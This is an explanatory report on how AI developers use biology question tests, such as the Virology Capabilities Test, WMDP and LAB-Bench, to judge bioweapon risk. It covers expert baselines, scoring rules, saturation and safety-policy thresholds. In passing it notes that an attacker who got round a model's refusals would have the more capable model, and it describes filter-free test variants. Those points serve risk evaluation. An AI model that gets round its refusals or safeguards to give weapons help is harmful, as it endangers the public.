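# Biology knowledge and troubleshooting tests that AI models have passed, and how developers responded

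## What do biology question tests have to do with AI safety decisions?

Companies that build large AI models test them on biology before release to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some tests cover facts. In the harder troubleshooting tests, each question describes a failed laboratory experiment and asks what caused the failure or what to do next. A low score was reassuring, because a model that could not match a trained biologist on a written test seemed unlikely to be much use to an amateur. Leading models now outscore virologists on these troubleshooting tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) noted that models had already outscored specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test that Ho and Berg considered more informative than the other common ones. Virologists with internet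 access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own sub-fields.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

The worry behind the tests is that a person with little training could make a known biological agent using help from a chatbot that would otherwise have to come from a specialist. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the few people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources for it, and that wide access to AI could supply some of what they lack. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that if enough malicious but otherwise average people have an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it.

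Others doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents attacks. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. If few people want to carry out an attack, the risk AI adds depends on how many of them lack only the skill, and that number is unknown.

A developer cannot observe this harm directly, so it uses question tests to look for signs of it in the model. The results help the developer judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments. In its biology example, if a model has biological abilities that could assist in making dangerous weapons, then stricter protections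 against misuse and theft must follow.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under two conditions. If the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far" from the policy's thresholds, the ordinary safeguards (AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2) were enough. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and make a follow-up assessment. Low scores on biology tests were evidence that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Once a model matches experts on these tests, they no longer provide that evidence, and the company needs either another reason to think the model harmless or the stronger safeguards.

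OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says it will delay deploying a model that poses an unacceptable risk, or add safeguards, until the risk comes down. Public release is the last of several such decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outsiders.

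A release of 30 October 2026 makes a good worked example. GPT-Rosalind-6 is OpenAI's model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but it declines fewer questions on topics that could serve either science or harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four biology question sets among its evaluations, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the figures for one of them, a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific:

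| | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions refused | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Correct, with no credit for refusals | 78.3% | 63.3% |

Both accuracy figures are based on the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by that measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. With the same adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the model's High rating. OpenAI offers the model only to organisations it approves, which must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who gets access.

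The rating alone probably does not explain why GPT-Rosalind-6 had such a narrow release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk, yet OpenAI released them for general use with filters that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. GPT-Rosalind-6 answers more of the sensitive questions, so more of the protection has to come from the choice of customers. In both cases, crossing a threshold changed the terms of release but did not prevent it.

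Anthropic's written policy once set heavier consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic dropped the automatic pause in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the remaining promises to delay apply to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, and they depend on what competitors do. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances, but no biology threshold now requires it to. Even so, GovAI traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly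 to company policies of this kind.

### Novices with known weapons, experts with novel ones

Safety policies draw two different lines in biology, and a model may be past one and well short of the other.

The lower threshold concerns novices and known weapons. Under the July 2026 wording of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in a science or engineering subject.

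The higher threshold concerns experts and novel weapons. To reach it, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic defines these terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top international programmes; the small number of specialists is in the hundreds; the potential harm is comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without this fixed baseline, each new model would look less dangerous simply because its predecessors were already helpful.

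The companies use different names for these lines:

| Company and policy | Help for novices with known weapons | Help for experts towards novel weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-3, which calls for ASL-3 safeguards | CBRN-4, which calls for safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1, with ASL-3 protections or better | CB-2, with protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses |
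| OpenAI | High | Critical |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | CBRN uplift 1, a "critical capability level" | No separate level |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and CB for chemical and biological. The columns match only roughly. Anthropic added its higher CBRN threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which is a different criterion from whether a model could replace a rare specialist. The company revised the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

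Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. This wording may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines its level by the resources of the people helped (low to medium) and the severity of the added harm.

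Troubleshooting and knowledge questions mainly help developers judge whether a model has crossed the novice threshold. For the expert threshold, developers have turned to other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 groups its automated biology tests by threshold, and those for CB-2, the expert threshold, involve designing sequences and predicting experimental results. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having the capabilities described by CB-1, the novice threshold, while conceding that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes it. It judges that Opus 5 has not crossed CB-2.

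### What a low score rules out

A percentage on these tests means little without an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. For example, a model score of 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test would be nearly double the virologists' average, though it would look mediocre by the standards of school exams.

A test of this sort works as a rule-out test. A low score is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't settle whether it has one. Ho and Berg make the same point about public question sets in general, writing that poor performance is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while strong performance is "highly ambiguous". To be useful to a weapon-maker, a model would need to know the answers, but it would also need other abilities, and the person using it could still fail.

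Even a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra share their weights, yet their unadjusted scores on the biological-risk test differ by 15 percentage points. A company that treated Astra's 63.3% as a measure of its knowledge would underestimate the model, because refusals lowered the score. An attacker who got around the refusals would have the more capable model. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, a cautious choice that tends to overstate what a model knows.

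A high score mainly leaves open the question of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, and a question test involves only the model. Measuring uplift takes an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have the model with a control group that does not. A question test is at best a knowledge proxy, a test of what a model knows that serves as an indirect sign of what it could help a person do. The name of one of the most common question sets, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reflects this limitation.

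Tacit knowledge separates answering biology questions from building a weapon. It is the practical know-how that people rarely write down, including manual skill and the judgement that comes from experience. Troubleshooting questions can test some of it, since an experienced virologist can often explain why an experiment failed. Ho and Berg observe that multiple-choice tests generally miss the physical skills people learn by doing. They add that real weapons work needs laboratories and equipment, which existing evaluations cover marginally at best. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development, outside the laboratory, is also less well understood. Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much these gaps weaken the evidence from a passing score.

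The gaps matter more because question tests were a large part of the evidence in mid-2025. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

### Three meanings of saturation

People who write about these tests often call them "saturated", but they do not always mean the same thing. The word can mean that models score close to the maximum, that they have passed the expert baseline, or that the scores no longer distinguish between different models or different levels of risk as they were meant to.

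Ho and Berg's article shows how easily the different meanings of "saturated" can be confused. Early on, they call two of the three most common tests largely saturated, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception, but towards the end they describe the public tests as "essentially entirely saturated". Both statements are defensible, because in June 2025 models scored well above the virologists on that test but well below 100%. The virologists averaged 22.1%, so a model that scores 60% has nearly three times their average and can still gain 40 points. The test can still rank models, because the next one may score 70%. But if the safety argument was that models know less than experts, it has already failed at 60%.

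A test can also stop distinguishing between models while their scores are still far below the maximum. An example from outside weapons risk is HealthBench, which OpenAI uses to grade answers to health questions. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. OpenAI believes the test is nearing a "noise ceiling". On a version for clinical work, the same two models scored 46.2 and 60.5, which shows progress that the older test no longer measured.

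To inform a release decision, a biology test needs to distinguish between levels of risk. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy change by saying that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. Tests in that position are saturated in the sense most useful for safety, which can happen at any percentage score.

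Developers have responded in four ways. Some adopted the safeguards for a threshold because they could not rule out that a model had reached it, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This is called precautionary activation. Some ran uplift trials, which directly measure what people can do with a model's help. Developers also built or commissioned harder tests, on which a low score might again be informative. And they began to describe the older question sets as weak proxies, whose results should carry less weight in judging real danger.

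## How are the tests built, and what did human experts score?

Virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), answering questions in their own sub-fields with internet access. Whether that score is low depends on how SecureBio, which developed the test, chose the questions, tested the experts and marked the answers. Other tests differ on these points. Experts averaged 31% on one, and the consensus of a group of experts scored 80% on another.

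### How SecureBio wrote and filtered the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a large virology conference. They had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work.

Other experts then reviewed and edited every question, with writers and reviewers unaware of each other's identity. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions using web search, and removed the ones they could answer. By the end, more than a third of the questions had been removed, leaving 322.

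The search filter matters for safety because a model adds little by giving an answer that an amateur could find on the web. On the remaining questions, a model could offer something a search engine doesn't. The filter also makes the test harder for the experts, because the internet was their main permitted aid.

Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio wanted images because laboratory troubleshooting often starts from an ambiguous picture, such as a photograph of cells. A model that can't process images can take only the text questions, and SecureBio also reports scores on those separately.

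SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology methods and a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. The questions cover dual-use virology methods, which could serve both beneficial research and misuse, and some closely related methods. Virologists use all of these techniques every day, and SecureBio notes that the test does not measure hazardousness in itself.

The questions also present a specific problem that has already been described. In a real laboratory, someone has to get far enough to encounter such a problem and then describe it well, which already takes some skill. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

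### How the experts took the test

To set the expert baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each a matching subset of the questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at SecureBio, describe the conditions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report that the experts averaged 22.2% on the VCT, almost the same as SecureBio's figure.

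SecureBio's announcement does not give the number of virologists who took the test (the 68 contributors wrote questions) or mention pay or any reward for doing well. These details would help readers judge how reliable the 22.1% is.

### Why one doubtful statement can cost the whole question

Much of VCT's difficulty comes from the marking. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must choose every correct statement and no others. On an ordinary multiple-choice test with four options and one right answer, blind guessing would score about 25%, which is higher than the virologists' average on VCT.

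An invented example shows how this works. A baker makes bread dough with dried yeast that foamed well in warm water. The kitchen is cold, and after an hour the dough has hardly risen. Which of these statements are correct?

1. The cold is slowing the yeast.
2. The yeast was dead before mixing.
3. Extra salt would speed up the rise.
4. The dough needs more time.
5. The baker should move the dough somewhere warmer.

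The answer key lists statements 1, 4 and 5. Each of the five statements can be in or out of an answer, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, and a blind guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, or about 3%. With four statements the chance would be 1 in 16, and with ten it would be 1 in 1,024.

Suppose a professional baker takes the test. She sees that the foam rules out dead yeast, knows that salt slows yeast down, and accepts statements 1 and 4. But she rejects statement 5 because a slow, cool rise gives bread more flavour, so she would leave the dough where it is. She matches the key on four of the five statements and has a good reason for differing on the fifth, but she scores zero, the same as someone who chose only the statement about dead yeast.

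Under this rule, someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get 59% of five-statement questions completely right, if the errors were independent. At 74% accuracy per statement, that falls to 22%, close to the virologists' average. This conversion is rough because real questions vary in length and one misunderstanding can cause several errors. Still, it suggests that a virologist who scores 22% on VCT may judge most of the individual statements correctly, though random guessing would get about half of them right.

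Zhang and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score for the same answers, called edit distance: the number of statements one would have to add or remove to reach the correct set. The professional baker would have a distance of 1, and the person who chose only the dead yeast would have a distance of 4. However, the expert baselines for VCT and its related tests use the all-or-nothing rule.

### Textbook facts and planted errors

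The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) began as an aid to "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Unlearning researchers need a test on which the treated model does badly while it still does well on tests of general knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Later users work with a smaller set. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, almost 500 fewer in total.

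Because WMDP is public, its writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information rather than the most dangerous facts, and they removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Ho and Berg thought that many of the questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because the makers had unlearning in mind rather than practical laboratory work. A student who has read the right textbooks could do well on such a quiz without having run an experiment. WMDP is therefore more of a proxy for knowledge than VCT, whose questions come from experiments that virologists had to carry out themselves.

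LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model could be a useful assistant in biology research. Its multiple-choice questions cover searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases and working with DNA sequences. These skills are general to biology, and FutureHouse did not design the test to measure dangerous abilities.

ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench closest to VCT. Its questions present published laboratory protocols with planted errors, and the test-taker must say how to correct the procedure. Ho and Berg questioned this method because planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people really make, and because someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

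Another problem with public question sets is that the answers may be online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found LAB-Bench questions posted in full on the web. A model may have been trained on the same pages, in which case its score partly reflects memory. *K-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents with scientists' real requests, describes LAB-Bench's successor, LABBench2, as using free-response tasks in more realistic contexts.

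### OpenAI's versions

OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA into short-answer questions, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI considers this version harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took it. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%.

Human experts had scored 79% on the original multiple-choice version, 37 points above OpenAI's median. The two groups were different people, so the format may not account for the whole gap, but its size suggests that the options made the questions considerably easier. Recognising a missing ingredient in a list of four suggestions is easier than noticing its absence unprompted.

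The open-ended version still relies on planted errors in well-known protocols, which OpenAI calls "egregious". For TroubleshootingBench, a newer test, the company wanted procedures that are not available online. It asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps significantly. The same scientists wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a subtle or realistic mistake in its execution and describing the failed result. After independent experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve other PhD scientists took it to provide a baseline.

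OpenAI uses two more question sets to test troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. One has 350 virology questions from SecureBio, some with images. The other is an unpublished multiple-choice set that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. Some of its questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, because answering them requires tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in it. Others are meant to be answerable only by someone who has tried the procedure.

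A model with web access could still find answers to some of these questions. For the SecureBio questions and the open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocks certain websites, runs a classifier that flags possible cheating, and has people review every flagged attempt.

### SecureBio's later written tests

SecureBio has since written three more question sets, all without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, roughly the methods that VCT left out. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on a few pathogens that a panel considered especially worrying for misuse. Both follow VCT's format. World-Class Biology has 96 free-response questions on advanced knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must contain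 and points it must not. SecureBio notes in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that experts often answer only part of a test. One expert answered just two World-Class Biology questions, so a comparison with that person means very little.

### Expert baselines side by side

| Test | Format | Expert score | Type of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | Multiple-response | 22.1% | Average |
| HPCT | Multiple-response | 31.0% | Average |
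| MBCT | Multiple-response | 32.5% | Average |
| OpenAI's virology set | Multiple-choice | 40% | Average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | 42% | Median |
| | | 54% | Consensus |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 80th percentile |
| OpenAI and Gryphon's tacit knowledge set | Multiple-choice | 63% | 80th percentile |
| | | 80% | Consensus |

The choice of statistic can decide whether a model counts as better than the experts. A model with 50% on the open-ended ProtocolQA would score above the median scientist but below the consensus. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile of expert scores, which is stricter than using the average. But the baseline includes only 12 scientists, so the figure depends on a few people near the top, and a different dozen could easily have changed it by several points.

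The two virology baselines, 22.1% and 40%, are harder to reconcile. SecureBio supplied the questions for both sets, and both test troubleshooting. OpenAI's model card doesn't explain how it obtained the 40%, so any explanation of the gap is partly a guess. One set has 350 questions and the other 322, and they may differ in difficulty. OpenAI also says it replaced an out-of-date virology evaluation with the latest version after outside reviewers commented on its testing, so more than one version has been in use.

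Marking is probably the larger factor. OpenAI lists its set as multiple choice. If each question had four options and one right answer, which OpenAI does not specify, an expert who knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 42%, close to the reported 40%. The two groups of experts may also have differed in their specialities or in the time they had.

Whatever the cause of the gap between the two baselines, a model that scored 35% would be well above the experts by one and below them by the other. A claim that a model has reached "expert level" in virology means little without the name of the question set and its scoring rule.

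### Are the expert scores too low?

A sceptic could argue that these baselines understate the experts' ability, because the marking is harsh, the time is short, and a virologist with no stake in the result might not try very hard. On this view, a model could outscore the experts without being more capable than they are.

All-or-nothing marking lowers the scores, but it applies to everyone who takes the test. Zhang and colleagues gave VCT questions to people without a biology background, who could search the internet but not use AI. These novices averaged 5.1%, although they had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts. The group was small, with ten people across all the written tests, but the experts' average was more than four times as high. The two groups would have scored about the same if the format outweighed everything else. Experts also fall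 well short of full marks on tests without the all-or-nothing rule, as the short-answer results in the table show.

SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key represents what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem, and individual experts were worse at finding that consensus than SecureBio had anticipated. The virologist who wrote the announcement recalls that during his PhD, people who got stuck would ask several colleagues, each with long experience of a particular technique, but the baseline rules forbade this. So the 22.1% is the score of a specialist working alone for half an hour at most, and a laboratory group would probably do better. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since the consensus of its 19 scientists scored 12 points higher than the median scientist.

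A consensus can also be wrong, or reflect the habits of the people who wrote and reviewed the question. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and asked how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". An expert with different training may lose points for a defensible answer, as the professional baker did. SecureBio suspects that the models do well because their training text contains the views of so many specialists. That could help them predict the majority's answer, which is not quite the same as knowing what will work at the bench. For a beginner, though, the majority's answer is usually a good starting point.

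None of this deals with incentives. A direct check would be to pay virologists according to their scores and see how far the average rises. It would have to nearly double to match the best model in SecureBio's first round, which scored 43.8%.

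## When did models overtake the experts, and what can the tests still show?

The best score on the full VCT rose from 43.8% in April 2025 to about 61% in November 2026, nearly three times the virologists' average. SecureBio ran all the tests in this table.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | June 2026 | about 54% |
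| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | November 2026 | about 61% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The last two rows come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which puts the newer model roughly three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

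SecureBio also compares models with individual virologists, each time on the questions that the virologist answered. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* puts their number at three dozen, so about two of them would have beaten o3. SecureBio reported in April 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore them all and GPT-5.5 was the second. This comparison can't measure any further improvement once a model outscores every virologist.

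According to SecureBio, models passed the average virologist in February 2024, fourteen months before it announced VCT. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk for SecureBio, Cai (2025) said that OpenAI's GPT-4o, another 2024 model, had matched the median virologist. A developer releasing a model that year could not have used VCT to find out that it had reached this level.

All-or-nothing marking makes the later gains look larger than they are. o3 judged about 85% of statements correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra about 91%, by the same rough conversion that gave 74% for the virologists. The share of wrong judgements fell from about 15% to 9%, which raised the score by 17 points under all-or-nothing marking.

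Gaps of two or three points between models deserve little weight. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. That spread is as wide as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor.

### Why other VCT scores do not fit the series

SecureBio tests every model on its public dashboard with the same pipeline and configuration. Other organisations often run VCT with a different set-up. For example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-source coding model, uses only the 101 text questions and finds the model roughly level with the human experts. The questions can also be asked in an open-ended format, without a list of statements to choose from.

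Press figures can be even harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that "the latest models" score 55% to 61%, but it doesn't name them or describe how they were tested. It says these scores are comparable to those of teams of top virologists. If true, this would answer the objection that the expert baseline measures people working alone, but the article doesn't explain where the comparison comes from.

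Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. The 54% in the table is the score without Codex.

Even SecureBio's figures for a single model can change. In April 2026 it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, its test of rare specialist knowledge. Two months later it reported 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test and described this as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score near 59% for GPT-5.5. The version or the settings had probably changed. The difference of about six points is twice the gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on VCT.

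### WMDP and LAB-Bench ran out of room first

The older tests became uninformative about a year and a half before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, gave eight biology tests to 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, with ten runs per test. Over that period, the best score more than quadrupled on VCT's text questions and more than doubled on ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, both parts of LAB-Bench.

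By April 2025 the best models had matched or passed the experts on the biology part of WMDP and on CloningScenarios. Justen's summary lists VCT's text questions, but not ProtocolQA, among the tests on which models had passed the experts. VCT is the harder test, and human experts had scored only about 22% on it, compared with 79% on ProtocolQA. A model could therefore score far higher on ProtocolQA than on VCT and still trail the experts only on ProtocolQA. This makes the order in which models pass expert baselines weak evidence of the order in which they acquire the skills.

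Two months later, Ho and Berg compiled published results for a wider set of biology tests. Models scored below experts on most of them in early 2023 and clearly above by June 2025. Ho and Berg describe scores as rapidly approaching 100% on most tests. However, Justen found that scores levelled off well below 100% on the biology part of WMDP and on two general tests of biology and medical knowledge. He suspected that this was due to saturation combined with errors in the tests.

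Errors in an answer key limit the score that correct answers can earn. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 92%, and it can score higher only by matching the key's errors.

Justen also used a formula that puts tests with different expert scores on one scale:

(model score − expert score) ÷ (100% − expert score)

A value of 0 means a model matches the experts, and 1 means a perfect score. On VCT, where the experts averaged 22.1%, o3 scores 0.28 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, scores 0.50, halfway between the average virologist and a perfect score. Nobody has established how many of VCT's answer keys are wrong, so the highest score a model could reach is unknown.

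### What refusals do to a score

Refusals can hide what a model knows, so SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected score, which covers only the questions the model answered. But a model can rank first on this score based on very few answers.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of refusals making a score hard to interpret. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), GPT-5.5 answered almost everything and scored 64.7%. Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score, but it refused over 90% of the questions. It also led on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), where it refused over half. Suppose a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right. Its corrected score is 70%, but its true score could be anything from 7% to 97%, depending on how it would have done on the other 90.

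The questions a model answers are also not a random sample. It presumably refuses the ones that look most hazardous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. SecureBio fades a result on its charts when the model refused more than 25% of the questions, and adds a warning sign when it refused more than 90%.

Smaller refusal rates can change a ranking too. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of questions and GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. The table shows three versions of each score, calculated from SecureBio's figures on the assumption that both published scores exclude refusals.

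| | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 57% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 53% | 55% |

GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first column, which is closest to what an ordinary user gets, and behind in the other two. The third column follows the cautious approach OpenAI takes in its own biological-risk test, which gives an advantage to whichever model refuses more.

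A better solution is to test a version that rarely refuses. SecureBio had access to "railfree" variants of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, from which OpenAI had removed the external filters and the trained tendency to refuse. GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions once OpenAI had switched off its filters, so it needed no such variant for that test. The main VCT series from 2026 is therefore much less exposed to this problem than the HPCT rankings. These figures describe what a model can do, though a member of the public using it with its safeguards on may get much less help.

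### VCT-v2 and the problem of shortcuts

A high score might also come from skill at taking tests. In the bread question, the cause given in statement 1 is the cold, and the fix given in statement 5 is to move the dough somewhere warmer. Someone who knows nothing about baking could guess that the two statements are either both right or both wrong, which cuts the possible answers from 32 to 16. Models have been trained on many exam questions and may pick up on patterns like this, or on subtler ones in how question writers phrase true and false statements.

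SecureBio describes VCT-v2, its updated version of the test, as "more shortcut-resistant". Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra does not say which shortcuts it removed or how. Some of the differences are visible in the question counts that the company Reflection gives in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

| | VCT | VCT-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only questions | 101 | 107 |
| Questions with an image | 221 | 172 |
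| Total | 322 | 279 |

The number of text questions rose even though the total fell by 43, so SecureBio must have written some new questions or removed the images from old ones, in addition to deleting weak ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If shortcuts had added, say, 15 points to its original score, its score on the new test should have been clearly lower. The similar scores are decent evidence that the model's VCT score reflects knowledge of virology, to the extent that the new version blocks the shortcuts. But the two tests may differ in difficulty. If SecureBio also corrected faulty answer keys or cut ambiguous questions, those changes would have raised scores and could have hidden a loss from the missing shortcuts. Giving both versions to the same group of virologists would help separate the two effects.

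### Which questions still tell models apart

A percentage score gives every question the same weight, including those that every model now gets right. SecureBio's dashboard, launched in June 2026, covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and SecureBio says it will use the results to detect when a test saturates. The dashboard also combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using a method from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Ho and Berg's article. A single index helps track the overall trend, but it can hide mixed results, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on one test and decline on another.

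Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, looked at individual tasks instead. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, they asked what test data can show about AI's new abilities. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing used in some large exams, such as the American GRE.

The theory treats each answer as a contest between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

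P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. Nobody has to know these numbers in advance. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses this version of the theory to predict how long tasks take people, estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from a record of which models succeeded at which tasks.

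Suppose two baking questions each have a discrimination of 1.5. The easy one asks which ingredient makes bread rise and has a difficulty of −2. The hard one asks why a particular loaf collapsed and has a difficulty of 1.5. An older model has an ability of 1 and a newer model has an ability of 2.

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Hard question | 32.1% | 67.9% |

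The two models have almost the same success rate on the easy question but differ by 36 points on the hard one. On a test with 80 questions like the easy one and 20 like the hard one, the older model would score about 86% and the newer one about 93%. Nearly all of that gain would come from the 20 hard questions, where the newer model's success rate is more than double the older one's. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the test was nearly solved and that progress was slowing.

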